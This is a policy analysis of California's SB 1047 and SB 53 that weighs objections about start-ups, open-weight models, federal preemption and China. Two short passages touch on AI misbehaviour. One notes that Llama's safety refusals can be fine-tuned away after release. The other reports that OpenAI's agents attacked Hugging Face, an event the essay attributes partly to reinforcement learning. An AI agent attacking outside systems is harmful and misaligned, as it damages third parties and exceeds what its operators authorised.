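The objection changed the text of both bills. Wiener wrote in July 2024 that he had added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047 to spare start-ups. He was trying to win over investors at the time, so he had a reason to emphasize that motive, but a minimum cost has few other obvious purposes. He also removed the penalty of perjury, which had alarmed founders. The higher revenue threshold in SB 53 was another concession to opponents.

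The burden on start-ups is much less likely to have decided the veto. Nearly all start-ups fell outside both bills, and SB 53 may eventually cover more of them because it lacks SB 1047's minimum training cost. A governor worried mainly about start-ups' legal costs would have had little reason to veto SB 1047 and sign SB 53.

Newsom's veto message further weakens this explanation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned of a chilling effect and then, less than two weeks later, faulted the bill for leaving out small models. Mowshowitz described the first warning as concern for "the little guy," which isn't quite what Newsom said. But the two positions do conflict, because extending the rules to small models would have discouraged many more developers, including those who share open models.

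Newsom's worry about California's dominance fits the two decisions better, because that dominance depends heavily on the large developers, and SB 53 was much easier on them than SB 1047. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the California Chamber of Commerce complained that the 2024 amendments to SB 1047 didn't address its concerns about liability and the bill's effect on the whole AI industry. A few days before he signed SB 53, Newsom said it "strikes the right balance" and "we worked with industry, but we didn't submit to industry," according to *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025).

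The fear of losing innovation probably contributed to the veto, mostly as concern about how the bill would affect large companies. Those companies were raising the same concern with Newsom, so it is hard to separate his own judgment about the economy from their influence on him.

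## The objection that the rules would harm open models

In September 2024, Newsom warned that SB 1047 could have a "chilling effect," particularly on the open source community, the people who publish AI models and build on published ones. The bill didn't ban the release of open models, but critics feared that a developer couldn't fulfill some of the bill's duties once other people had copies of its model, and so would stop publishing its most capable ones.

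### Why release makes a duty of care harder to meet

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for copies that other people have downloaded, and it usually won't know how those people have changed the model.

Changing a model's behavior takes very little computing. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a rough comparison between the amount of text used to train GPT-4 and the amount needed for fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change its models' behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as many. Yet the bill held the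 original developer responsible for versions that others had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and the committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from July 2024, explains how the bill could have affected Meta. The company trains its Llama models to refuse to help with cyberattacks or bomb-making, but it probably can't stop someone from downloading a model and fine-tuning the refusals away. If a company could owe millions of dollars because a later version of its model was too dangerous, a careful lawyer would advise against publishing the model. The threat was to future models, since Meta had trained its largest Llama model with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the bill's main threshold.

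### The critics' case

Fei-Fei Li, the best-known critic on this point, wrote in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* (2024) that developers can't predict every use of a model, and that liability for misuse would make them "pull back and act defensively." She also thought a "kill switch" would "devastate the open-source community," because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone might later delete. She argued that the bill would hurt universities too, because their students learn by studying open models.

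Many academics agreed. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber 2024) reported that faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students at Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles and other University of California campuses had signed a statement against the bill. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley, who signed the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto, added that the bill would kill the development of open models, which he called essential even for research on AI safety. Siddhartha Jain, a scientist at Nvidia, wrote in the same letter that the open source community depends on models trained by big organizations, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for those organizations to publish weights.

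Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to Wiener in June of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers," according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He added that nobody had developed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. Wiener replied that the bill "doesn't ban open sourcing." Meta had a commercial interest in open models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that giving away designs for servers and data centers had saved the company billions of dollars, and that he expected similar benefits from open models. Many people outside Meta also had an interest, since users had downloaded Llama more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

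Three open source organizations wrote to Wiener on 8 August: Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser; EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models; and Hugging Face, which hosts them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported AI regulation in general and praised the plan for CalCompute. But they objected that the developer of an open model can't control its users, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, had told Fortune in July that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but he thought the bill misunderstood the field, partly because public or philanthropic organizations might also train models large enough for it to cover.

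The comparison with a word processor is weak, because a criminal can write a ransom note just as well by hand. SB 1047 excluded harms from information that people could reasonably find elsewhere. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also pointed out in *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, that developers only had to take reasonable safeguards against a few specific kinds of catastrophe, not predict every use of a model.

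### How the amendments answered

The critics objected mainly to the shutdown requirement, the rules on derivatives (copies and modified versions of a covered model) and the standard of care. Wiener and the legislature almost completely addressed the objection to the shutdown requirement.

An early version of SB 1047 required the ability to shut down a model on every machine controlled by its developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It made an exception for some standard licenses, but the Chamber of Commerce found the wording hard to interpret. People running open models on rented machines therefore had some reason to worry. In June the Assembly committee limited this requirement to unmodified copies and other derivatives under the developer's control, so Li's warning about a kill switch was already out of date when she published it in August.

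Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, raised the same concern in a letter that the House Science Committee Democrats published. She cited a federal report that had advised against restricting open models for the time being and recommended monitoring their risks. Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that a developer had no duty to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. The final text that the California Legislature passed made this clear. Under that text, developers also had to protect models from theft and report incidents only for the copies they controlled. Users still faced one small risk, because the operator of a very large cluster had to be able to shut down a customer's models if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, but few people running an open model would have needed that much.

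The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning that Wiener added in August protected people who adapt open models. Calvin noted that only a person's own spending counted, so someone who adapted a model that others had already fine-tuned wouldn't inherit their costs. But the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog understood the amended bill to leave the original model's developer responsible for modifications below the threshold, and removing a model's safeguards is one of the cheapest modifications. The drafting error in the final text might have excluded such versions, but a company could hardly have relied on a mistake that a court might correct.

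Wiener softened the standard to "reasonable care" and clarified that a harm counted only if the model had caused or "materially enabled" it. Calvin explained that a developer would not be responsible if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model just as easily without its help. But the exception for publicly available information didn't apply to information that people could get only from other covered models. If two companies had each published a large model that could explain how to make a weapon, neither could have argued in its defense that the other's model provided the same information.

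Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz called the amendments "window dressing," according to SC Media. But they made a real difference to the shutdown duty and to start-ups that adapt models. His criticism was more accurate for companies like Meta.

### What the final bill left open

SB 1047's duty of care and its ban on unreasonably risky releases still covered derivatives, including copies outside the developer's control. It was unclear what reasonable care meant for a model whose safeguards other people could remove. A court would have compared the developer's precautions with those of its competitors, most of which kept their weights private and could monitor their users. The bill did not specify whether courts should allow for that difference.

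It was also unclear whether a developer could defend a release by pointing to its benefits. Understanding AI observed that a model might help someone carry out a $500 million cyberattack and still prevent more damage than it caused, by helping defenders find weaknesses in their systems. By comparison, the article said, nobody would ban trucks just because a few people turn them into bombs. The change to "reasonable care" probably strengthened this defense, since courts applying that standard often weigh an activity's value against its risks.

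The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave the supporters' answer: "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." Nobody can recall published weights. If tests showed that fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could turn a model into a competent adviser on biological weapons, its developer ought not to publish it, even if withholding it did some harm to the open source community. This argument is convincing for a model that dangerous, but not for a harmless one that a developer withholds because its lawyers are worried. The restriction seemed sensible to people who thought large models might soon enable a catastrophe, while others saw only the harm it would do to open source development.

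After the legislature passed the bill, Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) acknowledged "many of the positive changes" but still warned of serious harm to open source. Its main example was that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the compute thresholds with no legal requirement to update them as AI proved safe. This overstated the problem, because the bill required yearly updates reflecting the scientific literature and reserved a board seat for the open source community. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley made a more modest criticism in the law school's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*. He said the amendments had reduced the harm but thought compliance would "still be a significant burden," since developers can't track changes people make to open models.

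### Open models under SB 53

SB 53 gives developers of open and closed models the same publication duties. The law defines "deploying" a model to include letting other people modify or copy it, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. A large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer handles foreseeable catastrophic risks from deployment, which would include misuse of downloaded copies. But the developer chooses its own approach, and the framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" weights.

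The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law has no shutdown requirement, which critics had called a barrier to open source. It also doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| Question for an open developer | SB 1047 as vetoed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it publish the weights? | Yes, unless the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Yes, with a transparency report |
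| Must it be able to shut down downloaded copies? | No | No |
| Can the state seek damages over a modified copy? | Possibly, if the developer failed to take reasonable care | Not under SB 53 |
| Must it report incidents involving downloaded copies? | No | Arguably, if it discovers a critical safety incident |
| When does a person who fine-tunes the model become a developer? | At 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million | Above 10^26 operations of their own |

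SB 53's incident reporting rule may be broader than SB 1047's. Developers must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" their frontier models, and the rule isn't limited to copies they control. If a downloaded copy contributed to a catastrophe, the original developer would probably have to report it after finding out, though a heavily modified copy might no longer count as the developer's model.

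Open source groups seem to have accepted SB 53 without campaigning for it. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarized the opposition as five business groups, none of them from the open source world. Meta, the most prominent American publisher of open models in 2024, welcomed the law. Mozilla was still willing to fight California over AI. In 2026 it and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, joined a letter campaign against part of SB 1000, a separate AI transparency bill, because they said that part conflicted with open source licenses. Free software organizations disagree about AI law, however. Software Freedom Conservancy's *California AI Transparency Act amendment under consideration in SB 1000*, a template for letters supporting the bill, accuses the companies of "purposely misunderstanding open source licensing."

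### What Li's appointment shows

Newsom picked Li as one of the Working Group's three leaders, though he could have chosen many AI experts who had not publicly attacked SB 1047. That suggests he took her objections seriously, or at least wanted her approval for whatever came next. She also had political weight, as Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had sided with her against the bill.

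Li later joined the statement that SB 53 moved California towards the group's principles, although the law kept a compute threshold of the kind she had called "arbitrary" and did nothing about bias or deepfakes. In 2024 she had called SB 1047's neglect of those harms its most alarming feature. But SB 53 dropped the shutdown duty and the new liability, so those may have been the provisions she objected to most.

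This is still limited evidence about Newsom. He appointed Li after the veto, when he needed respected experts to show that he wasn't simply siding with the industry. She shared the leadership with two others, their report endorsed no bill, and their joint statement was mild. Concern for open models fits both his decisions, since he voiced it shortly before the veto and then signed a bill without the provisions that had caused it. But removing those provisions also helped companies that keep their models closed, so he could have made the same decisions mainly for their sake.

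### The gap between open and closed models

In July 2024 the most powerful open model was Meta's largest Llama, which Understanding AI judged slightly weaker than the leading closed models. In late 2026 the best open models were only months behind the best closed ones.

In 2024 the Berkeley professor Ion Stoica told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. Newsom vetoed the bill, but the best open model is Chinese anyway. The gap might have been wider if the bill had become law.

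California can enforce a law against a company with offices or customers in the state, but it has much less power over a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights and does no other business in California. If SB 1047 had led Meta to withhold a model, Californians could soon have downloaded a similar one from abroad. Strict duties on the developers California can reach would therefore mostly delay the spread of a dangerous ability. A delay of a few months may still be useful, for example if it gives software companies time to fix weaknesses before attackers everywhere have the same tools.

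The state's limited reach weakens disclosure rules less. If a closed model is the first to show a dangerous ability, an honest report from its developer gives people warning of what open models will probably be able to do within a year. The legislature foresaw part of the problem and wrote in SB 53's findings that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

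A state can also regulate the websites that distribute models, wherever the developers are. From 1 January 2027, a separate California law on labeling AI-generated content will forbid hosting platforms from knowingly offering generative AI systems that don't add the required disclosures to their output. The Build identifies Hugging Face and GitHub as the obvious targets, but points out that the rule has no minimum size and also covers a small project's download page. A similar rule on catastrophic risks would reach Chinese models that SB 53 can't, but it would directly burden the sites that the open source community depends on.

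## The objection that Washington should act instead

A state's limited reach is also a reason to leave frontier AI to the federal government. A model trained in San Francisco can help someone attack a power grid in Ohio or make a weapon abroad. Only the federal government can draw on intelligence agencies, negotiate treaties and set one rule for the whole country. Several of SB 1047's best-known opponents said they wanted Congress, not California, to set rules for frontier models.

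### Expertise and conflicting state laws

In its August 2024 letter warning Wiener that engineers would leave the state, OpenAI (2024) also argued that the dangers SB 1047 addressed were matters of national security. It said that most of the government's experts on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons work for federal agencies, and that states building their own teams would compete for the same few people and spread the expertise more thinly. It added that a "patchwork of state laws" would do less for innovation than a federal policy, and suggested that states concentrate on subjects such as biased hiring and deepfakes.

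The argument about expertise is convincing for testing. Judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen may require classified knowledge, which California doesn't have. SB 1047 left the tests to developers, but a court might still have had to decide whether a company's precautions against biological weapons were reasonable. A state board would also have approved guidance on the subject. SB 53 requires much less knowledge of weapons, because officials mainly check whether a company has published its framework, followed it and reported its incidents. A governor who doubted the state's expertise therefore had some reason to treat the two bills differently.

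A patchwork of state laws was only a prediction in 2024, because SB 1047 would have been the first of its kind. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Companies have to keep track of the differences, but they face three similar laws rather than fifty conflicting ones.

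### The letters from Congress

Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter to Wiener on 7 August 2024, which the committee's Democrats published. She wrote that the evidence was thin and that the bill would hurt open models and California's economy, but she did not say that the subject belonged to Congress.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats (Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, Lou Correa, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters) asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Lofgren had already given most of their reasons. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and expected "very little public safety benefit" from the bill, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). To prevent attacks with weapons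 of mass destruction, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons.

Four days later, in a letter to the speaker of the Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued outright that California should defer to Congress. They wrote that they had often defended the state's laws against preemption, including its privacy laws and its special powers over air pollution. They thought AI was different because the United States had to protect its lead over China and because the federal government would have to negotiate international rules. The need for international rules doesn't distinguish AI from air pollution, since governments also negotiate over carbon emissions and California still regulates cars. National security is a better reason to treat AI differently. But Lofgren and Eshoo also said they would support SB 1047's whistleblower protections, so they weren't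 asking California to stay out of AI regulation entirely.

Because Lofgren came to the federal argument last, it was probably not what turned her against the bill.

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed SB 1047 but had no general objection to California acting when Washington would not. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful," according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). But she told KQED that California, as the birthplace of AI, had "the responsibility to do the right thing." She also denied trying to hurt Wiener because he might run against her daughter for her seat. In Pelosi (2018), *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, she had praised his bill on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike.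 Federal regulators had recently repealed their own net neutrality rules.

Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, pointed out that Congress had produced no alternative. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi called it surprising that its members, "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation", would obstruct a state.

### Newsom's answer

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) disagreed that California had no role in regulating the national security implications of AI. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act, as long as it rested on evidence.

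Newsom rejected in writing the argument that Washington should act instead, even though members of his own party had just made it and he could have blamed Washington for the veto with little political risk. He might have done so to keep his options open, or because governors don't like to admit that their state lacks a power. But a year later he signed a state law on the same subject. If he had vetoed SB 1047 because frontier AI was a federal matter, he should have vetoed SB 53 too, unless something in Washington had changed.

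Lofgren welcomed the veto. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she repeated that the issue belonged at the federal level and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation then urged her and other California members of Congress to act, starting with the whistleblower protections they had said they supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

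### The moratorium of 2025

The next major proposal in Congress was to stop the states from regulating. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority but excludes provisions that mainly concern other policy. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate's commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban so that states would have to pause their AI laws to remain eligible for additional money from a federal broadband program, as Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* explains.

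Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some laws, but the deal collapsed on the final night of voting. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment that Blackburn had sponsored with the Democrat Maria Cantwell, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since only Thom Tillis voted no and Cruz must therefore have voted to remove his own proposal once it was certain to fail.

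The moratorium had been the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). It would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so it might have left frontier models without state or federal regulation for up to ten years. Companies that supported the moratorium were accepting that risk, though supporters could argue that a pause would give Congress time to write a national law.

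### OpenAI's request to Newsom

On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the Assembly, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, wrote to Newsom. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or a safety agreement with a federal agency such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI evaluates models for national security risks. He did not ask Newsom to leave frontier models to Congress. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and had already committed to working with CAISI.

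Lehane's point about duplication was reasonable, because describing the same precautions in three formats adds little safety. He also wrote that federal agencies could use sensitive information to run tests that no state could. But his proposal required only that a company sign an agreement, not that it keep to it, and California could not have enforced the European code or the federal agreements. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the letter an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage," meaning that OpenAI wanted to choose the regime that suited it best.

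### How SB 53 makes room for federal rules

SB 53 gives companies a much narrower version of what Lehane requested. Under the text published by Counsel Stack, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's rule on incident reports. The federal standard must be meant to address catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. Once a developer declares to the office that it will use the substitute, it satisfies the state's rule by meeting the federal standard and violates SB 53 if it does not meet that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

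Suppose a federal agency published voluntary guidance for reporting serious incidents within ten days, and California designated it as an alternative to its own reporting rules. A large developer that chose the federal route and then concealed an incident could owe the state up to $1 million, even though no federal official could enforce the guidance. California could also receive less information, because the federal standard does not have to require any reports to the state. If every developer reported to Washington instead, the Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only when a federal agency chose to share it.

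The pathway covers nothing else in the law, so a developer with a federal testing agreement still has to publish its safety framework and transparency reports and protect its whistleblowers. The provision resembles a small part of what OpenAI requested in its letter, but that doesn't prove the letter caused it.

In his signing message, Newsom conceded that oversight of AI safety, particularly where it concerns national security, "involves joint work with the federal government." He promised to align California's rules with federal standards only if those were at least as protective, and he wanted the legislature to keep "the high bar established by SB 53." If Congress passed weaker standards and preempted state law, California would have to accept them regardless of his promise. Newsom also can't bind the legislature or his successor, who takes office in January 2027.

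### The executive order of December 2025

Ten weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump tried to achieve by executive order part of what the Senate had refused. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states on that list, much as Cruz's plan had done. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state laws. He exempted laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but not laws on catastrophic risk.

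The order criticized only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Two other provisions were more dangerous to SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure and reporting duties. One directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The other directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state rules.

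An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025) expected "legal hurdles" for this reason in *AI Executive Order Targets State Laws and Seeks Uniform Federal Standards*. Colorado remained the main target in 2026, while SB 53 remained in force. In July, a new federal proposal against state AI laws again named Colorado's ban, although the state had already repealed its law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). In October, Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* described Colorado as the test case in the courts.

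### Federal proposals in 2026

Members of Congress spent much of 2026 working on frontier AI rules. Their proposals differed mainly in what developers would have to do and whether states could keep their own laws.

| Date | Proposal | Duties for developers | Effect on state frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft | Public safety frameworks, audits twice a year, liability of up to $1 million a day | Preempts them for three years |
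| September | Senate talks, with no published text by mid-month | Duty of care against catastrophic risks; the government could block a release | Preempts them |
| Late September | White House accord with AI companies | Voluntary commitments | None |
| 19 November | SAFE AI Act, an outline of a House bill | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency powers to stop a model | States may go further |

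Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led work on the June draft. They used SB 53's revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's audits and daily penalties would have made the federal rules stricter than California's. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards.

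In exchange, states would have given up the power to pass stronger laws on how companies develop models until the preemption expired. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said this would turn the present floor "into a federal ceiling." House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

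The Senate negotiators were considering rules closer to SB 1047. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarized a Reuters report that Cruz, majority leader John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a duty of care for the most advanced models. They were also discussing letting the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. SB 1047 would not have given any California agency that power. The senators still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

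The White House preferred voluntary promises. While Newsom was deciding on that year's AI bills, company executives met Trump in Washington and endorsed a plan that favored self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The September accord is voluntary, so companies can abandon it more easily than a legal duty. In 2024, Wiener made the same complaint about the industry's earlier promises.

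The November outline shows that federal rules need not replace state ones. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Someone can therefore want Congress to regulate frontier models without wanting California to stop. The case for stopping the states depends on the costs of conflicting laws, and those costs have been modest so far.

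### Whether the objectors backed federal rules

People who oppose a state law because they want a federal one should support federal rules when they get the chance. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported in 2024. The bills would have given the federal AI Safety Institute a basis in law, widened access to computing for research, and supported AI education. None would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophe. In 2025 the company asked the White House for federal preemption while states had at least 781 AI bills pending, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*.

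In 2024 OpenAI told Wiener that frontier models were a federal matter. It changed its approach after its agents attacked Hugging Face. On 22 August 2026 it asked California to add stronger cybersecurity rules to SB 53 and require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Goryachev (2026). Perhaps it had concluded, as supporters of SB 1047 had been saying since 2024, that Congress would not act soon.

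Of the eight members of Congress who wrote to Newsom, Scott Peters has the record that best fits the objection. He helped release the June 2026 draft, which would have imposed federal duties and overridden California's.

Lofgren and Khanna told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret opposing SB 1047. Most of the other signers declined to comment or did not respond. Khanna said "the better way to regulate it is at the federal level" and called for an AI Safety Institute with power over reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful actions. He blamed that method for the attack. His proposed institute would be much stronger than the one that existed in 2024, which wrote guidance and could not regulate anyone. But in 2024 he had also warned that SB 1047 would punish entrepreneurs, according to Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*. That objection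 would apply equally to a federal law with the same duties.

In September 2024, Newsom's alternative to SB 1047 was no binding rules of this kind, rather than a federal law. Two years after Lofgren said that Congress was moving, the country still had no comprehensive AI law. It would be unfair to blame Lofgren and Khanna for that, because their party was in the minority in the House throughout this period. The attack on Hugging Face also doesn't refute the view that federal rules would be better.

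### Whether Washington made SB 53 easier to sign

Newsom gave federal inaction as a reason for signing SB 53, which his office called "particularly important given the failure of the federal government" to enact a sensible AI policy. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared this concern, writing in a paper for a hearing on AI risks that federal efforts to regulate AI "continue to be dismantled."

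Congress had not passed a frontier law by September 2024 either, so its inaction alone can't explain why Newsom changed course. The bigger change was in the White House. In his veto message, he could cite the AI Safety Institute's work under President Biden as a model of careful policy. By the time he signed SB 53, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and White House advisers had campaigned for the moratorium. Newsom therefore had much less reason in 2025 than in 2024 to hope that federal agencies would deal with the risks.

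The defeat of the moratorium also removed a reason to wait, because California no longer faced an immediate choice between its AI laws and federal broadband money. Wiener added the duties on developers to SB 53 about a week after the Senate vote. But he had also just received the Working Group's final report, so the timing doesn't show which event mattered more to him.

The threat of preemption might have discouraged Newsom from signing SB 53, because a new state law would invite a lawsuit or a loss of funding. But it could also have encouraged him, because a state with a law already in force has more influence over the federal law that replaces it. The June 2026 draft, for example, uses definitions from SB 53. Newsom seems to have had this influence in mind, since he wrote in his signing message that California could provide "a blueprint" for policies beyond its borders.

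These pressures help explain why Newsom wanted a frontier AI law in 2025, though he had already promised to work on one in his veto message, before Trump won the 2024 election. They explain much less about why he accepted SB 53 in particular. A federal retreat was, if anything, a reason for California to demand more of developers, but SB 53 demanded less than SB 1047.

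## The objection that the rules would help China

Several opponents who wanted Washington to regulate frontier AI also worried that a strict California law would help China. They argued that requiring American developers to test their models, hire auditors and pay for harm they failed to prevent would slow them down, while Chinese developers, who aren't subject to California law, would lose no time. In their view, even a short delay could do lasting damage because advanced AI may affect which country has the stronger economy and military. Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, made the point in June 2024, calling SB 1047 "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves."

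### How often opponents made the argument

Midha spoke only of "adversarial countries," but his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, named China in its August 2024 letter to Wiener. The firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that this was the worst time to burden the industry. It also warned that California might lose developers to other countries, including China. It then set out its detailed objections under seven headings, none about China.

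The warning about losing developers to China is hard to take seriously, because China has itself required companies since 2023 to pass a government security review before they offer chatbots to the public. Jeffrey Quesnelle of the start-up Nous Research commented on the *Open Letter* that asked for a veto. He wrote that his company had begun moving its offices out of California, and that moving to another state is much easier than moving to another country. If a laboratory moves to Texas, the United States has not lost it to China.

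OpenAI mentioned China once in its letter to Wiener, writing that a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its advantage over "countries like China." Wiener complained that the company had failed to "criticise a single provision" of his bill. The argument about China fits his complaint, because it would count against any state law on frontier models, however mild.

Lofgren and Eshoo raised China near the end of their letter to the speaker of the Assembly, after their points about evidence and open models. They wrote that the United States was ahead but its lead was "by no means guaranteed." Twelve days earlier, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren had expressed concern about American competitiveness but named no rival.

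Some other opponents came close to the argument. SIIA and CTA (2024), two technology trade associations, told Newsom that the bill would weaken national security and push users towards "less safe foreign models." The venture capital association NVCA (2024) warned that the bill would harm America's global leadership. Its September request for a veto added that the bill would hamper the companies building defenses against dangerous models "developed elsewhere" (NVCA, 2024). The trade group NetChoice (2024) and seven other organizations used Europe as their foreign example, to warn of what regulation does to a technology sector. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) discussed only small businesses, open models and duplication of federal work.

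The table shows how many of these ten letters name China and how many make the broader claim that the bill threatened American leadership or competitiveness.

| Letter against SB 1047 | Date in 2024 | Names China | Warns about American leadership or competitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | 2 August | Yes, twice | Yes |
| NVCA, to the Assembly | 6 August | No | Yes |
| House Science Committee Democrats, letter by Lofgren | 7 August | No | Yes |
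| Lofgren and Eshoo | 19 August | Yes, once | Yes |
| OpenAI | 21 August | Yes, once | Yes |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | 22 August | No | No |
| NetChoice and seven other groups | August | No | No |
| SIIA and CTA | 30 August | No | Yes |
| NVCA, to Newsom | 12 September | No | Yes |
| *Open Letter* | September | Not in the letter itself | No |

Three of the ten letters mention China, and seven mention American leadership. Readers in 2024 would have taken the other four to be about China too, so counting only the word "China" slightly understates how often the argument appeared. Opponents also used it outside their letters. The Nation (2024) reported that critics warned the bill would hand America's lead to China, put founders in jail, and end open models. Rahul Sood, who runs the start-up Irreverent Labs, signed the open letter and commented, "Who would you rather win, China or America?"

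Even so, China was not the main objection in any of the ten letters. Most of them gave far more space to liability, vague wording, open models and the lack of agreed safety tests.

### Whether SB 1047 would have helped China

None of the letters gave an estimate of how long the bill would have delayed a developer. The delay would have depended mostly on how much testing the bill added, since the large laboratories had already promised to test their models. A company could also have started training its next model while still testing the last one.

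The objection that the rules would help China gets stronger as Chinese developers catch up. Suppose the bill had delayed each release by three weeks. That would be about 6 percent of the American lead if the best American model were a year ahead of the best Chinese one, but almost a quarter if it were only three months ahead.

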